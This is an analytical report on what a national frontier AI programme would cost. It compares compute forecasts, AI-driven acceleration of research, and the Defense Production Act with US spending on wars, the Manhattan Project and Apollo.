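| 2026 | $500 billion | approaching $1 trillion a year (Epoch AI) |
| 2027 | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion (JPMorgan) |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | growth of 12% (Morgan Stanley) or a fall of 10% (Capital Economics) |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | $2 trillion, largest cloud companies only (Apollo) |

Many readers thought these numbers absurd in 2024, but investment is running about a year ahead of the forecast. The largest sites are close to it. Aschenbrenner expected one with about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, and xAI has been aiming for 1.4 million at Colossus 2 in Tennessee. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, growing by a factor of 3.3 a year, which is almost exactly the assumed rate.

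The later years of the forecast look much less secure. The power drawn by the largest site doubles only every ten months. At that pace, the largest site would draw about 28 GW in 2030 if the largest in 2026 drew 1 GW. The price of the trillion-dollar cluster may also be too high on Aschenbrenner's own assumptions. A cluster with ten thousand times the compute of a $500 million one would cost about $450 billion after eight years of 35% annual improvement in compute per dollar, though Aschenbrenner expected the need for new power plants to raise costs and called the figures rough. Total investment of $8 trillion would be four times Apollo's consensus for the cloud companies. Other firms will probably not supply the missing $6 trillion, so the forecast now depends on the economic transformation that Epoch AI describes.

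### Keeping up in a slowdown

Slower growth would make it much easier for a government already at the frontier to keep up. A state that matches the leading laboratory today and then keeps its budget flat, renting whatever compute the money buys, would have 2.2 times as much compute after three years. That would be about 3% of the leader's total if the leader had quadrupled its compute every year, but nearly 60% if the leader's spending had grown by only 19% a year.

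Slower growth makes it harder for a newcomer to catch up. When a laboratory quadruples its stock of chips every year, three quarters of them are less than a year old, so a rival can get most of the way to matching it with one year of heavy spending. When the stock grows by half each year, only a third of the chips are that new, and the rival has to buy as many as the leader would in three years at its current rate. The rival should at least pay less for them than the leader did, because it would buy at current prices.

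The slowdown may also come after the bill has grown large. If the $50 billion bill tripled in 2027 and again in 2028, then rose by 19% a year, it would reach about $640 billion in 2030. That is 16% of Britain's GDP but 2% of America's, which is far from a war economy by the share test.

A government's p might meanwhile fall below 1, meaning that the same money buys less compute than it did a year earlier. Once the laboratories are buying most of the world's compute, any state that wants more has to outbid them. Chip rents rose by 30% in the first months of 2026 alone. If a government that rents its chips faces a rise of that size over a year and gets no better chips, its p is 0.77, and quadrupling its compute would multiply its bill by more than five.

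Progress would continue when growth in compute slowed, but competition between laboratories would depend more on how well each used the compute it had.

### When AI speeds up the research

AI agents that do research might cut the bill. The best evidence on their effect comes from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured by Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

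METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The tests also use well-specified tasks, so they may overstate the models' abilities. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

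To double the pace of progress, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast, because progress also comes from larger training runs. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last.

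What this does to the bill depends on how work and compute combine. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the pace of progress in methods is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers ten times as productive and compute stays the same, progress speeds up about 3.5 times. A laboratory that kept its old pace could instead cut its research compute to about a seventeenth of what it was, so AI makes a fixed amount of research much less expensive.

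A frontier laboratory has little reason to take that saving. If its researchers produce ten times as many ideas, it could make progress ten times as fast by also raising its research compute tenfold to test them. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to do this. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of the acceleration, but growth in compute for experiments remains a possible one. If Anthropic did raise experiment compute in proportion, AI's own share of the acceleration drops from 80% to 44%, and the extra compute accounts for another 36%. The calculation assumes that each additional chip costs the same as the last. If extra compute becomes steeply more expensive, a laboratory would buy less of it, and AI's share would be larger.

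Anthropic's accounts are consistent with Tadepalli's argument. In early 2026, the same period in which METR found the acceleration, its research compute was costing about three times as much per year as in 2025. Some of the increase may be because rising revenue let the company afford more, but there is no sign that AI agents have let it spend less. Dean forecast that in 2027 the leading company would use 35% of its compute on experiments and only 5% to 10% on running the AI researchers that design them.

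A state programme would also have to spend more if its agents were worse than the leader's. They might well be, because laboratories use their best models internally before releasing them. Under Tadepalli's formula, a programme whose researchers worked half as fast as the leader's would need 2.3 times as much research compute to match the leader's progress. AI research agents therefore probably make it more expensive to stay at the frontier, at least while rivals can spend what they save on more experiments.

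### Limits by agreement

Rivals might agree to stop. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November 2026 to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Laboratories would agree on the limits and would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

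If a limit held, so that the most capable permitted model needed no more compute next year than this year, g would be 1. With p at 1.3, the cost of that compute would fall by 23% a year, and better methods would lower it further. A government that was behind could then catch up on a steady budget, because the frontier would have stopped moving. The bill would jump each time the parties raised the limit, but the timing would depend on safeguards as well as on who had the most money.

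The proposal is not yet binding, and OpenAI says in the same post that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". A limit on capability would also leave laboratories free to spend more on serving customers or finding cheaper ways to reach the limit. Restricting research compute, a policy that Tadepalli thinks the Anthropic evidence favours, would limit spending more directly.

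## How much of national income have wars and past state projects taken?

US GDP was at an annual rate of $33.0 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Equibles' *Gross Domestic Product (GDP)*, a copy of the official series. The reference bills of $4 billion, $50 billion and $125 billion are therefore about 0.01%, 0.15% and 0.38% of national income. Budget records allow a comparison of these shares with US spending on wars, peacetime defence and the country's two most famous state research projects.

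### American defence spending since 1940

In fiscal year 1940, the United States spent 1.7% of GDP on national defence. By 1944 the share was 38.3%, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Historical Tables*. It fell to 3.6% by 1948, then the Korean War raised it from 5.0% in 1950 to 14.2% in 1953. These figures use older estimates of GDP. With the newer estimates in the White House's *Historical Tables* (2020), the 1944 share would be about 37%.

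The White House series for later decades covers the defence spending that Congress votes each year. This spending reached 9.2% of GDP in 1968, during the Vietnam War, fell to 4.6% by the end of the 1970s and rose again to 6.0% in 1986. After the Cold War it dropped below 3%. It was 3.2% in 2019 and has probably stayed close to that since.

The Cold War shares are more relevant to a frontier programme than the wartime peaks because the United States kept them up for so long. Between 1962 and 1986, defence spending never fell below 4.6% of GDP. The government conscripted soldiers until 1973, but it did not ration food or stop factories from making cars. It bought most of its weapons from private companies and paid for them with ordinary taxes and borrowing.

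### The Second World War

Other countries devoted even more of their income to the war than the United States did. The table gives military spending as a share of national income, from Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*.

| | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1% | 2% | 11% | 31% | 42% | 42% |
| Britain | 15% | 44% | 53% | 52% | 55% | 53% |
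| Germany | 23% | 40% | 52% | 64% | 70% | no figure |
| Soviet Union | no figure | 17% | 28% | 61% | 61% | 53% |
| Japan | 22% | 22% | 27% | 33% | 43% | 76% |

The national figures use slightly different measures of income, and the Soviet figures are in prewar prices, so small differences between countries mean little. For similar reasons, the American share is a few points higher than in the budget records.

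The change was unusually fast as well as unusually large. In two years, the Soviet Union moved 44% of its national income from civilian to military use, Britain 38% and the United States just over 30%.

The United States could do this with less hardship for civilians because its economy was growing so fast. Harrison puts American output in 1944 at nearly twice its 1938 level, partly because many factories had stood idle before the war. Even after the military took 42%, the output left for other uses was about as large as the whole economy's output in 1938. A government that starts a large programme when most workers and factories are already busy lacks this spare capacity and has to take more of what it needs from other users.

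### How governments ran a war economy

Governments made changes of this size by controlling production as well as by spending. In the United States, officials gave war contracts priority ratings, and factories had to fill higher-rated orders first. The system began to fail when agencies issued more top-rated orders than industry had the materials to fill. From 1943 the government instead divided the available steel, copper and aluminium among its agencies, which passed on quotas to their contractors.

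Bans on civilian production freed factories for war work. The historian Christopher Tassava explains that many executives had resisted converting their plants because they feared losing customers to competitors that kept making civilian goods. The government's ban on civilian car production in February 1942 applied to every carmaker, so none could gain on the others by refusing to convert.

People were earning more while the shops had less to sell, which would normally push up prices. The government froze most prices at their March levels in the spring of 1942, and rationed goods such as tyres, petrol, sugar and meat. Households needed coupons as well as money, so a rich family could not simply buy up a poor family's share.

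Taxes and saving left people with less to spend. Federal receipts rose from an average of about 5% of GDP in the 1930s to 20.5% in 1944, when personal and corporate income taxes supplied 79% of them, according to the White House. Total federal spending that year was 42.7% of GDP, so the government borrowed about 22% of GDP. It raised much of this by selling war bonds, which employers and public campaigns pressed workers to buy. Britain made some saving compulsory by treating part of its income tax as a loan that the state would repay after the war.

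The American government also drew people into the armed forces, which grew from 1.6 million in 1941 to 11.4 million in 1944, mostly through conscription. This left employers short of workers just as their orders rose.

Detailed controls did not guarantee success. Japan's economy was highly centralised, but Japan raised its military share sharply only in 1944, shortly before the economy collapsed. The Soviet Union mobilised more of its income than Britain did, despite what Harrison calls an "administrative shambles" early in the war. Harrison concludes that it mattered more whether a country could keep food, fuel and materials moving under extreme pressure. Britain was small and relied on imports, but it managed this because it was rich, had good transport and administration, and could still trade by sea. Japan and Italy lost access to imports and could not make up for this by planning more.

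### The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme

Advocates of a national AI project often cite the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. Each took about 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009).

*How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts NASA's peak share at 0.8% of GDP. The Congressional Research Service gives NASA's 1966 funding as $4.5 billion, including $3.0 billion for Apollo. The total implies a share closer to 0.6%. The two figures may measure different things, such as money approved and money spent. On either figure, the civilian space programme took a larger share of national income than the atomic bomb did.

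The Manhattan Project nevertheless depended far more on compulsion. It could use a AAA priority rating, the highest available, to get scarce materials ahead of other war work, and the government forced homeowners off land the project wanted. When copper ran short, the project borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind its magnets. It needed these privileges because it was trying to build new industries during a war that already took more than a third of national income. Most of its rivals for steel and engineers were other military programmes, and outbidding them would have achieved little.

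Secrecy was also easier in wartime. The Manhattan Project was first estimated to cost about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but it had cost $2.2 billion by 1946. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls essentially a "blank check", although they knew almost nothing about the project. Defence spending was $79 billion that fiscal year, which made the project's spending easy to hide.

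Apollo involved some compulsion. In April 1962, President Kennedy gave it the government's top priority rating, known as DX, which put its contractors' orders ahead of most others. But the economy remained a peacetime one. Contractors recruited engineers with job offers and bought most of what they needed at market prices, while other companies kept making consumer goods. Congress knew what it was paying for and approved the money every year.

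The two projects therefore differ greatly on the compulsion test, even though their peak shares of national income were similar. The powers a programme needs seem to depend less on its total cost than on how scarce its inputs are and who else wants them.

### The reference bills on the same scale

The table applies each historical share to today's US GDP of $33 trillion.

| | Share of US GDP | Equivalent today |
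|---|---|---|
| Lowest reference bill | 0.01% | $4 billion |
| Middle reference bill | 0.15% | $50 billion |
| Highest reference bill | 0.38% | $125 billion |
| Manhattan Project, at its peak | 0.4% | $130 billion |
| Apollo alone, 1966 | 0.4% | $130 billion |
| All of NASA, 1966 | 0.6% to 0.8% | $200 billion to $260 billion |
| Defence, 2019 | 3.2% | $1.1 trillion |
| Defence, 1986 | 6.0% | $2.0 trillion |
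| Defence, 1968 | 9.2% | $3.0 trillion |
| Defence, 1953 | 14.2% | $4.7 trillion |
| Defence, 1944 | 38.3% | $12.6 trillion |

Even the highest bill would take a slightly smaller share of national income than the Manhattan Project did at its peak, and the middle one would take well under half the project's peak share. At its 2019 share, the defence budget would be about 21 times the $50 billion bill. Measured by share of national income, an American programme at current prices is far from a war economy.

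Growth in spending could change this by 2030. If a $50 billion bill doubled every year, it would then take 2.4% of today's GDP, still a smaller share than the United States spent on defence in 2019. If it tripled every year, it would take 12%, not far below the Korean War peak. The Korean War brought back wage and price controls, which suggests the two tests would be hard to separate at that level of spending.

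### Private investment in AI

Private companies already spend far more on AI than any of the reference projects cost. Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet together had about $97 billion of capital spending in 2020. Their total passed $400 billion in 2025 and should exceed $800 billion in 2026, according to *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). The 2026 figure is 2.4% of US GDP, about three times NASA's peak share even on the higher estimate.

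This percentage is easy to misread because the companies also build in other countries. The comparison of worldwide AI investment, nearly $1 trillion a year, with 3% of US GDP is also easy to misread. It gives a sense of scale, but it compares the whole world's spending with one country's income, so it does not show AI's share of the American economy.

Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the large cloud companies' capital spending takes place in the United States. At that rate, the five companies would invest about $560 billion there in 2026, or 1.7% of GDP. This figure includes some spending that isn't for AI and leaves out AI data centres built by other companies, so it could overstate or understate total AI investment.

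A more careful method starts from national statistics. Epoch AI adds up spending on data centre construction, an estimate for networking equipment, and company spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend. This attributes all the extra computer spending to AI, so it would overstate AI investment if ordinary offices were also buying more machines, and understate it if they were buying fewer to save money for AI.

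Even spending inside the United States pays partly for foreign output, because many of the chips and servers are imported. Statisticians count a server bought from Taiwan as investment and then subtract it as an import, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that in the third quarter of 2026, growth in computer and software investment added about as much to GDP growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted.

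Imports should count in the share test, since the buyer pays for a chip wherever it was made. They matter less for the compulsion test, because a chip made in Taiwan does not use American factory capacity that another customer needs. A country that imports its chips can therefore spend a great deal on AI with relatively little strain on its own industry. Construction and power supply strain it more because they need local workers and equipment.

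There are already signs that AI investment is displacing other investment. US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter, while housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3%. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributes the fall to data centres squeezing out home building, though one quarter's figures can't establish the cause. McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* reports that US data centre investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, but total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP because companies invested relatively less in other things.

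In April 1942, the US government stopped most private construction that it had not approved, including most new houses. If data centres are now crowding out houses, they do so by raising the price of labour, materials and credit. The result for someone who wants a house may be similar, but no official has to decide which projects go ahead.

The private build-out may become larger still. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that completing 183 GW of American data centres by 2032, along with work on later projects, would cost $10.3 trillion over eight years, or an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. By the same method, the railway boom of 1870 to 1890 averaged about 2.2%, the interstate highways and the internet boom 1.1% each, canals 0.66% and electrification 0.5%. Xu Chao reported these figures in Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, and adds that the AI share would still be about 3% even if the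 economy grew unusually fast, at 4% a year after inflation.

The projection may be too high. Even if all of the five companies' spending in 2025 and 2026 counted towards the $10.3 trillion, investment would have to average about $1.5 trillion a year for the next six years. JPMorgan expects AI capital spending, including spending outside the United States, to level off at around $1.4 trillion. But if the projection is right, private companies will spend a larger share of national income on AI than the government spent on defence in 2019.

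### Projects with an end date

In one respect, comparing a frontier programme with the Manhattan Project and Apollo makes it look easier to sustain than it is, because both projects ended. The Manhattan Project lasted five fiscal years and Apollo fourteen. Funding for each rose quickly, then fell quickly once the work was done or nearly done, so a government could treat the peak as a temporary sacrifice. A frontier programme has to pay for the next generation of chips after its first peak.

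The difference is clearer in total costs than in peak years. The whole Manhattan Project cost about 1% of one year's wartime GDP. A frontier programme costing 0.15% of GDP a year would pass that total in about seven years, and one costing 0.38% would do so in less than three. Apollo cost $19.4 billion in all, or about 2.6% of 1966 GDP. The $50 billion programme would take 17 years to match that share on a flat budget, but a little over four if its budget doubled every year.

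Both projects also had a fixed goal, and the government was their only customer. The Congressional Research Service contrasts them with federal research on energy technology, which grew rapidly after the oil crisis of 1973. That research had several goals, some of them in conflict, and its results had to appeal to private companies. It never took more than about 0.1% of GDP in a year, but over 35 years it cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars, compared with $98 billion for Apollo. When oil prices fell in the 1980s, funding for most of the programmes fell too.

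A frontier programme would have no natural end, like the energy research, but its costs would be closer to Apollo's. The nearest precedent for that combination may be Cold War defence, which the United States funded for over four decades even though the cost depended partly on what a rival was spending. But the defence budget supported a large permanent workforce and bases and factories across the country, which gave many members of Congress a reason to protect it. A few data centres with a small research staff would have fewer supporters in Congress.

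## Could the United States pay for one, and would it need emergency powers?

All three reference bills would take a smaller share of American income than the Manhattan Project did at its peak, but the money might not buy enough chips and electricity. In July 2025, Berg and Ho worked out how much computation the country could put into a single training run by the end of 2027 if it spent the same share of GDP on AI as it once spent on NASA.

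### What $244 billion a year would buy

Berg and Ho assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years. They set aside a fifth for costs other than hardware, which left $195 billion a year for chips and servers. In 2025, each dollar of hardware bought about 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second, and they expected this figure to rise by 30% a year. Three years of purchases would therefore provide 1 + 1.3 + 1.3² = 3.99 times as much compute as the first year's, or about 1.7 × 10²² operations per second. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so the project would own roughly 17 million H100-equivalents.

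They then supposed that all the chips worked on one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Chips reach only about 40% of their theoretical top speed in training, because they spend much of the time waiting for data. On the other hand, they run twice as fast if the model's numbers take up 8 bits instead of 16. The total is:

1.7 × 10²² × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

That is about 5,700 times the computation used to train GPT-4. The price assumption holds up. At $40 billion per gigawatt and OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, 17 million H100-equivalents would cost about $760 billion, close to the $732 billion the project would spend.

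Berg and Ho made a second estimate from Nvidia's sales. They valued the AI hardware already in the United States at $99 billion and projected that buyers would add about $230 billion a year. That would give the country about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, which they calculated could perform 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. This looks too high. With the 40% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic of the first estimate, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁹, and reaching 3 × 10²⁹ would require 65% utilisation. The discrepancy matters little, because the lower total is close to Berg and Ho's headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹.

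In the first estimate, the government buys 17 million H100-equivalents of its own, whereas in the second it takes over nearly every AI chip in the country, including chips that companies would have bought anyway.

### The electricity it would need

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW of power, which is almost certainly too low. They started from the 10,200 watts that an eight-H100 server requires, added 10% for cooling and other overheads, and assumed that chips would become 40% more energy-efficient each year. They then multiplied the result by the 40% utilisation. But a chip that performs 40% of its maximum number of operations draws far more than 40% of its maximum power, since it uses electricity while it waits for data. A data centre also needs enough power for times when all its chips are busy. Without the utilisation factor, the requirement is 18.5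 GW.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres held nearly 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt. At that ratio, 27 million would need 30 GW. For 7.4 GW to be enough, each gigawatt would have to support four times as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI's did. OpenAI's ratio has improved by about a third a year since 2023. Two more years at that pace would reduce the requirement to 17 GW, so 18.5 GW is a reasonable figure for the end of 2027.

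The higher figure of 18.5 GW weakens Berg and Ho's argument that power would not hold the project back. They noted that companies planned to install 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, which would cover 7.4 GW but less than half of 18.5 GW. They also suggested enlarging a planned site at Abilene, Texas, or Homer City, Pennsylvania, with electricity from nearby plants, which they thought would take about 2% of Texas's generating capacity or 6% of Pennsylvania's. For an 18.5 GW site, the shares would be about 10% and 29%.

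A frontier programme could avoid most of this difficulty. It would use most of its compute for experiments, which can run in separate data centres, and it could be much smaller. The $50 billion bill corresponds to OpenAI's compute in 2026, and forecasters expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW at the end of the year. American power stations produce a little under 500 GW on average, so 6 GW is just over 1% of that. US electricity demand has grown by 2.1% a year over the past five years, according to official figures reported by ConstructConnect, a construction data company. At that rate, demand rises by 6 GW about every seven months.

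### Private spending has passed the estimate

American companies now invest more in AI than Berg and Ho imagined the government spending. Epoch AI puts US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. That is about $450 billion a year.

The stock of chips is also ahead of Berg and Ho's projection. About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If that number grows by a factor of 2.5 to 3 in 2026, and the United States hosts 75% of the total, as Song and colleagues report, the country will have 30 million to 36 million by the end of 2026. Berg and Ho expected it to have 27 million by the end of 2027.

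Other customers already use almost all of these chips, so a government with $50 billion to spend would struggle to find spare ones, or spare power to run new ones. It could outbid other customers, pay a private laboratory to do the research, or order the owners of existing compute to hand some over. The table compares these options for a programme the size of OpenAI, which would need about 7 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, around a fifth of the American stock.

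| | Outbid other customers | Pay a private laboratory | Take compute by order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost to the budget | $50 billion, or $56 billion to $59 billion once prices rise | A negotiated share of the laboratory's research costs | About $50 billion in payments to the owners |
| Effect on other users | Compute costs everyone 11% to 18% more | Small, unless the laboratory rents more compute | Customers lose about a fifth of US AI compute |
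| Legal power | Money from Congress | Money from Congress | Priority orders or allocation; seizure would need a new law |

### Outbidding other customers

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If the government rented as much, 85% to 90% would remain for everyone else. If supply is fixed for the year and other customers' total spending stays the same, prices would rise by 11% to 18%, because the same money would be buying less compute. The government would pay the higher price too, which would raise its bill to between $56 billion and $59 billion.

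The true increase might be smaller if many customers cut their use of compute rather than pay more, or larger because long contracts tie up much of the stock and the government would be bidding for the rest. Chip rents rose by about 30% in early 2026 without any government programme, so the industry could evidently absorb an increase of this size.

Renting would become much harder if the programme grew faster than the supply of compute. By the same reasoning, a government that took 40% of the world's compute would push prices up by two thirds, and it might then look for ways to avoid paying the higher prices.

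A government that built its own data centres would eventually add to the supply, but the largest sites take up to two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI. In the meantime, the highest reference bill of $125 billion would add about an eighth to worldwide demand for chips, buildings and electrical equipment.

Whether the government rented or built the compute, other users would pay higher prices, and that part of the cost would not appear in the federal budget.

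### Paying a private laboratory

A research contract puts less strain on the market because the laboratory already has chips, staff and working software. Paying for all of Anthropic's research and development would have cost the government about $19 billion a year at the early 2026 rate, and would cost more now. A share of the results would presumably cost less. Prices would rise only if the laboratory rented extra compute to do the government's work.

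The main drawback is that the two sides have to agree on terms. In early 2026, Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred using its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted those limits removed and threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence, if the company refused. Lawfare reports that within days the administration had apparently dropped that threat and instead designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

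The dispute was over how the military could use a finished model. A contract for frontier research would raise harder questions, such as who decides what to study and whether the company may sell the results. The government and the company could probably settle most of these through negotiation and money.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, during the Korean War. The original law gave the president most of the tools of a war economy, including the power to requisition property, control prices and wages, settle labour disputes and restrict consumer credit. Congress let those four powers expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

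Two of the surviving powers let the president compel companies. The president can issue a priority or "rated" order, like those of the Second World War, which requires a company to accept a government contract and fill it first. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities by deciding who gets them and on what conditions. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes priority orders as routine in defence procurement, including for software and IT services. The government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, when officials divided aluminium and copper between military and civilian users. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* suggests keeping allocation for emergencies.

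The Act also lets the government make loans, guarantee private loans, and buy or promise to buy goods that the country needs for its defence. These powers involve no compulsion. Purchases and subsidies totalling more than $50 million for one shortage need an act of Congress, although the president can waive this requirement in an emergency or to prevent a severe shortage, as the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains.

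AI chips would probably qualify under the Defense Production Act. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) argues that the government could use the Act to buy chips for a publicly owned computing service and put its order ahead of everyone else's. Dodge notes that Congress widened the Act's definition of national defence in 2003 to cover critical infrastructure, including computer systems. President Biden used the Act to make AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests, in an order since rescinded.

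The fund that pays for these purchases is tiny compared with a frontier programme. It can carry over no more than $750 million from year to year. That would buy roughly 17,000 H100-equivalents at about $45,000 each, including the building, or 1% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The Pentagon has asked for $30.4 billion for the fund in fiscal year 2027, mostly for things like minerals, chemicals and munitions. Almost all of that depends on a separate budget bill, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*.

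A government that relied on the Act would also risk having it expire. It lapsed in October and November 2025. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), the Senate Appropriations Committee's text of a later stopgap bill, extends it only to 11 December 2026. The president signed that bill in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. During a lapse, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts. They can arguably still place priority orders under contracts that already carry a rating, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*.

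A bill before Congress would renew the law for five years but limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41 to 0. Under the bill, a president would have to declare an emergency before using priority orders for a frontier programme. That may not be much of an obstacle, since President Trump has already declared one over energy.

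### Priority orders in the pandemic

The Covid-19 pandemic was the Act's largest recent test. By November 2020, federal agencies had used it in 43 contracts and agreements worth about $3.9 billion, according to *Defense Production Act* (2020), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress. By September 2021, GAO had counted 73 priority contracts and orders, and 60 projects and other actions to expand production. It credits the priority orders with speeding the delivery of more than 800 million N95 masks, and the expansion projects with raising American capacity by over 50 million masks a month.

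Vaccine makers had a more mixed experience. By December 2020 the government had put priority ratings on 18 vaccine contracts, yet manufacturers told GAO that they sometimes waited weeks for essential ingredients, according to the trade publication FreightWaves. Bown's *COVID-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* finds that the early contracts yielded hundreds of millions of doses by early 2021, but that European factories soon overtook American ones. The government also spent more than $18 billion developing and buying vaccines, so it is hard to say how much the priority ratings contributed.

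AI chips would present a similar problem. A priority order could make Nvidia serve the government before its other American customers, but it would not create more chips, so a larger share for the government would leave fewer for other buyers. Dodge cites a warning in another GAO report that those buyers could include a maker of lifesaving medical equipment already short of semiconductors.

The order would also have little force over the Taiwanese factories that make most of Nvidia's chips.

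### Taking compute by order

The simplest legal way for the government to get existing compute would be a priority order to the cloud companies. Companies can normally reject priority orders for things they do not supply, but cloud companies already rent out computing power. Rozenshtein thinks the government's legal position weakens the further it moves from priority access to existing products, and courts are sceptical when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous laws. An order for a fifth of the country's AI compute would very likely end up in court.

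Allocation would go further by letting the government divide the cloud companies' capacity among users, as it once did with metals. The law is worded broadly enough to support this, but no court has ruled on a comparable use.

Outright seizure would require Congress to pass a new law. President Truman tried to seize the steel industry in 1952 to keep it producing during a labour dispute, but the Supreme Court stopped him, as Forever Wars' *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* recounts. Berg and Ho write that the government could use the Defense Production Act to requisition electricity supplies, but the Act's requisition power lapsed in 1953.

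None of these methods would save much money. The government pays for goods it obtains through priority orders, and the Constitution requires just compensation for property it takes. Seven million H100-equivalents would therefore still cost roughly what OpenAI pays. If the government paid the old price, it would avoid the 11% to 18% increase, or $6 billion to $9 billion a year on a $50 billion bill. But other customers would then lose compute they had contracted for, and some would sue.

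Speed is a better reason to use compulsion. The cloud companies have committed much of their capacity for years ahead, and an order could release in weeks what a new data centre would take a year or two to provide. An order could also create a much larger project than the market would allow. Berg and Ho estimate that combining the country's AI compute would give one project four to five times as much as the largest existing one. But this one-time gain would mean closing most of the AI services that people and companies already use.

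Companies might also combine their compute voluntarily. The Defense Production Act lets the government arrange agreements among private companies and gives those companies some protection from competition law, but they would still need a reason to share with their rivals.

### Priority for power equipment

The government is most likely to use compulsion to get electricity, since shortages of transformers and other grid equipment can delay a data centre that already has its chips. Under the Defense Production Act, the Trump administration gave the Energy Department authority over priority orders for energy supplies in March 2026, and in April the president declared grid equipment, gas, coal and oil essential to national defence. These declarations did not identify projects or funding, according to ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment Energy Project Bottlenecks*.

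The government then awarded some of the $1 billion that Congress had set aside in 2025. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists up to $425 million to upgrade 13 coal-fired power plants, up to $75 million for a coal export terminal and $42 million for a gas pipeline. Another award of up to $50 million supports a two-year project to add 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. A 6 GW programme would need about twenty times that much power.

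A federal data centre might get its equipment sooner than a private one by placing priority-rated orders. In August 2026 the Energy Department approved a directive, set out in its *Priorities and Allocation Program* (2026), to make sure that the contractors who run its laboratories know how to use these ratings. A rated order for transformers would delay some other customer, perhaps a utility or a hospital, but it would affect only one industry and a few hundred machines, which is far from a war economy. The Pentagon routinely places orders of this kind.

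### What the government runs now

The federal government has a large AI programme, but not a frontier one. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Energy Department and its national laboratories to use AI to speed up scientific research. The department plans three new AI supercomputers for it. *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* describes two: Solstice, with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, and Equinox, with 10,000. Both will be at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. The third, Lux, will have about 10,000 AMD chips at Oak Ridge in Tennessee.

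Each of these chips does a little more than twice the work of an H100, so the three machines together equal roughly 275,000 H100s. That is about 16% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, perhaps 4% of what it will have a year later, and slightly less than the single data centre that Anthropic rents in full from xAI. Solstice, which accounts for most of the total, may not be ready for some time. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* describes both of the laboratory's machines as in the early stages of development.

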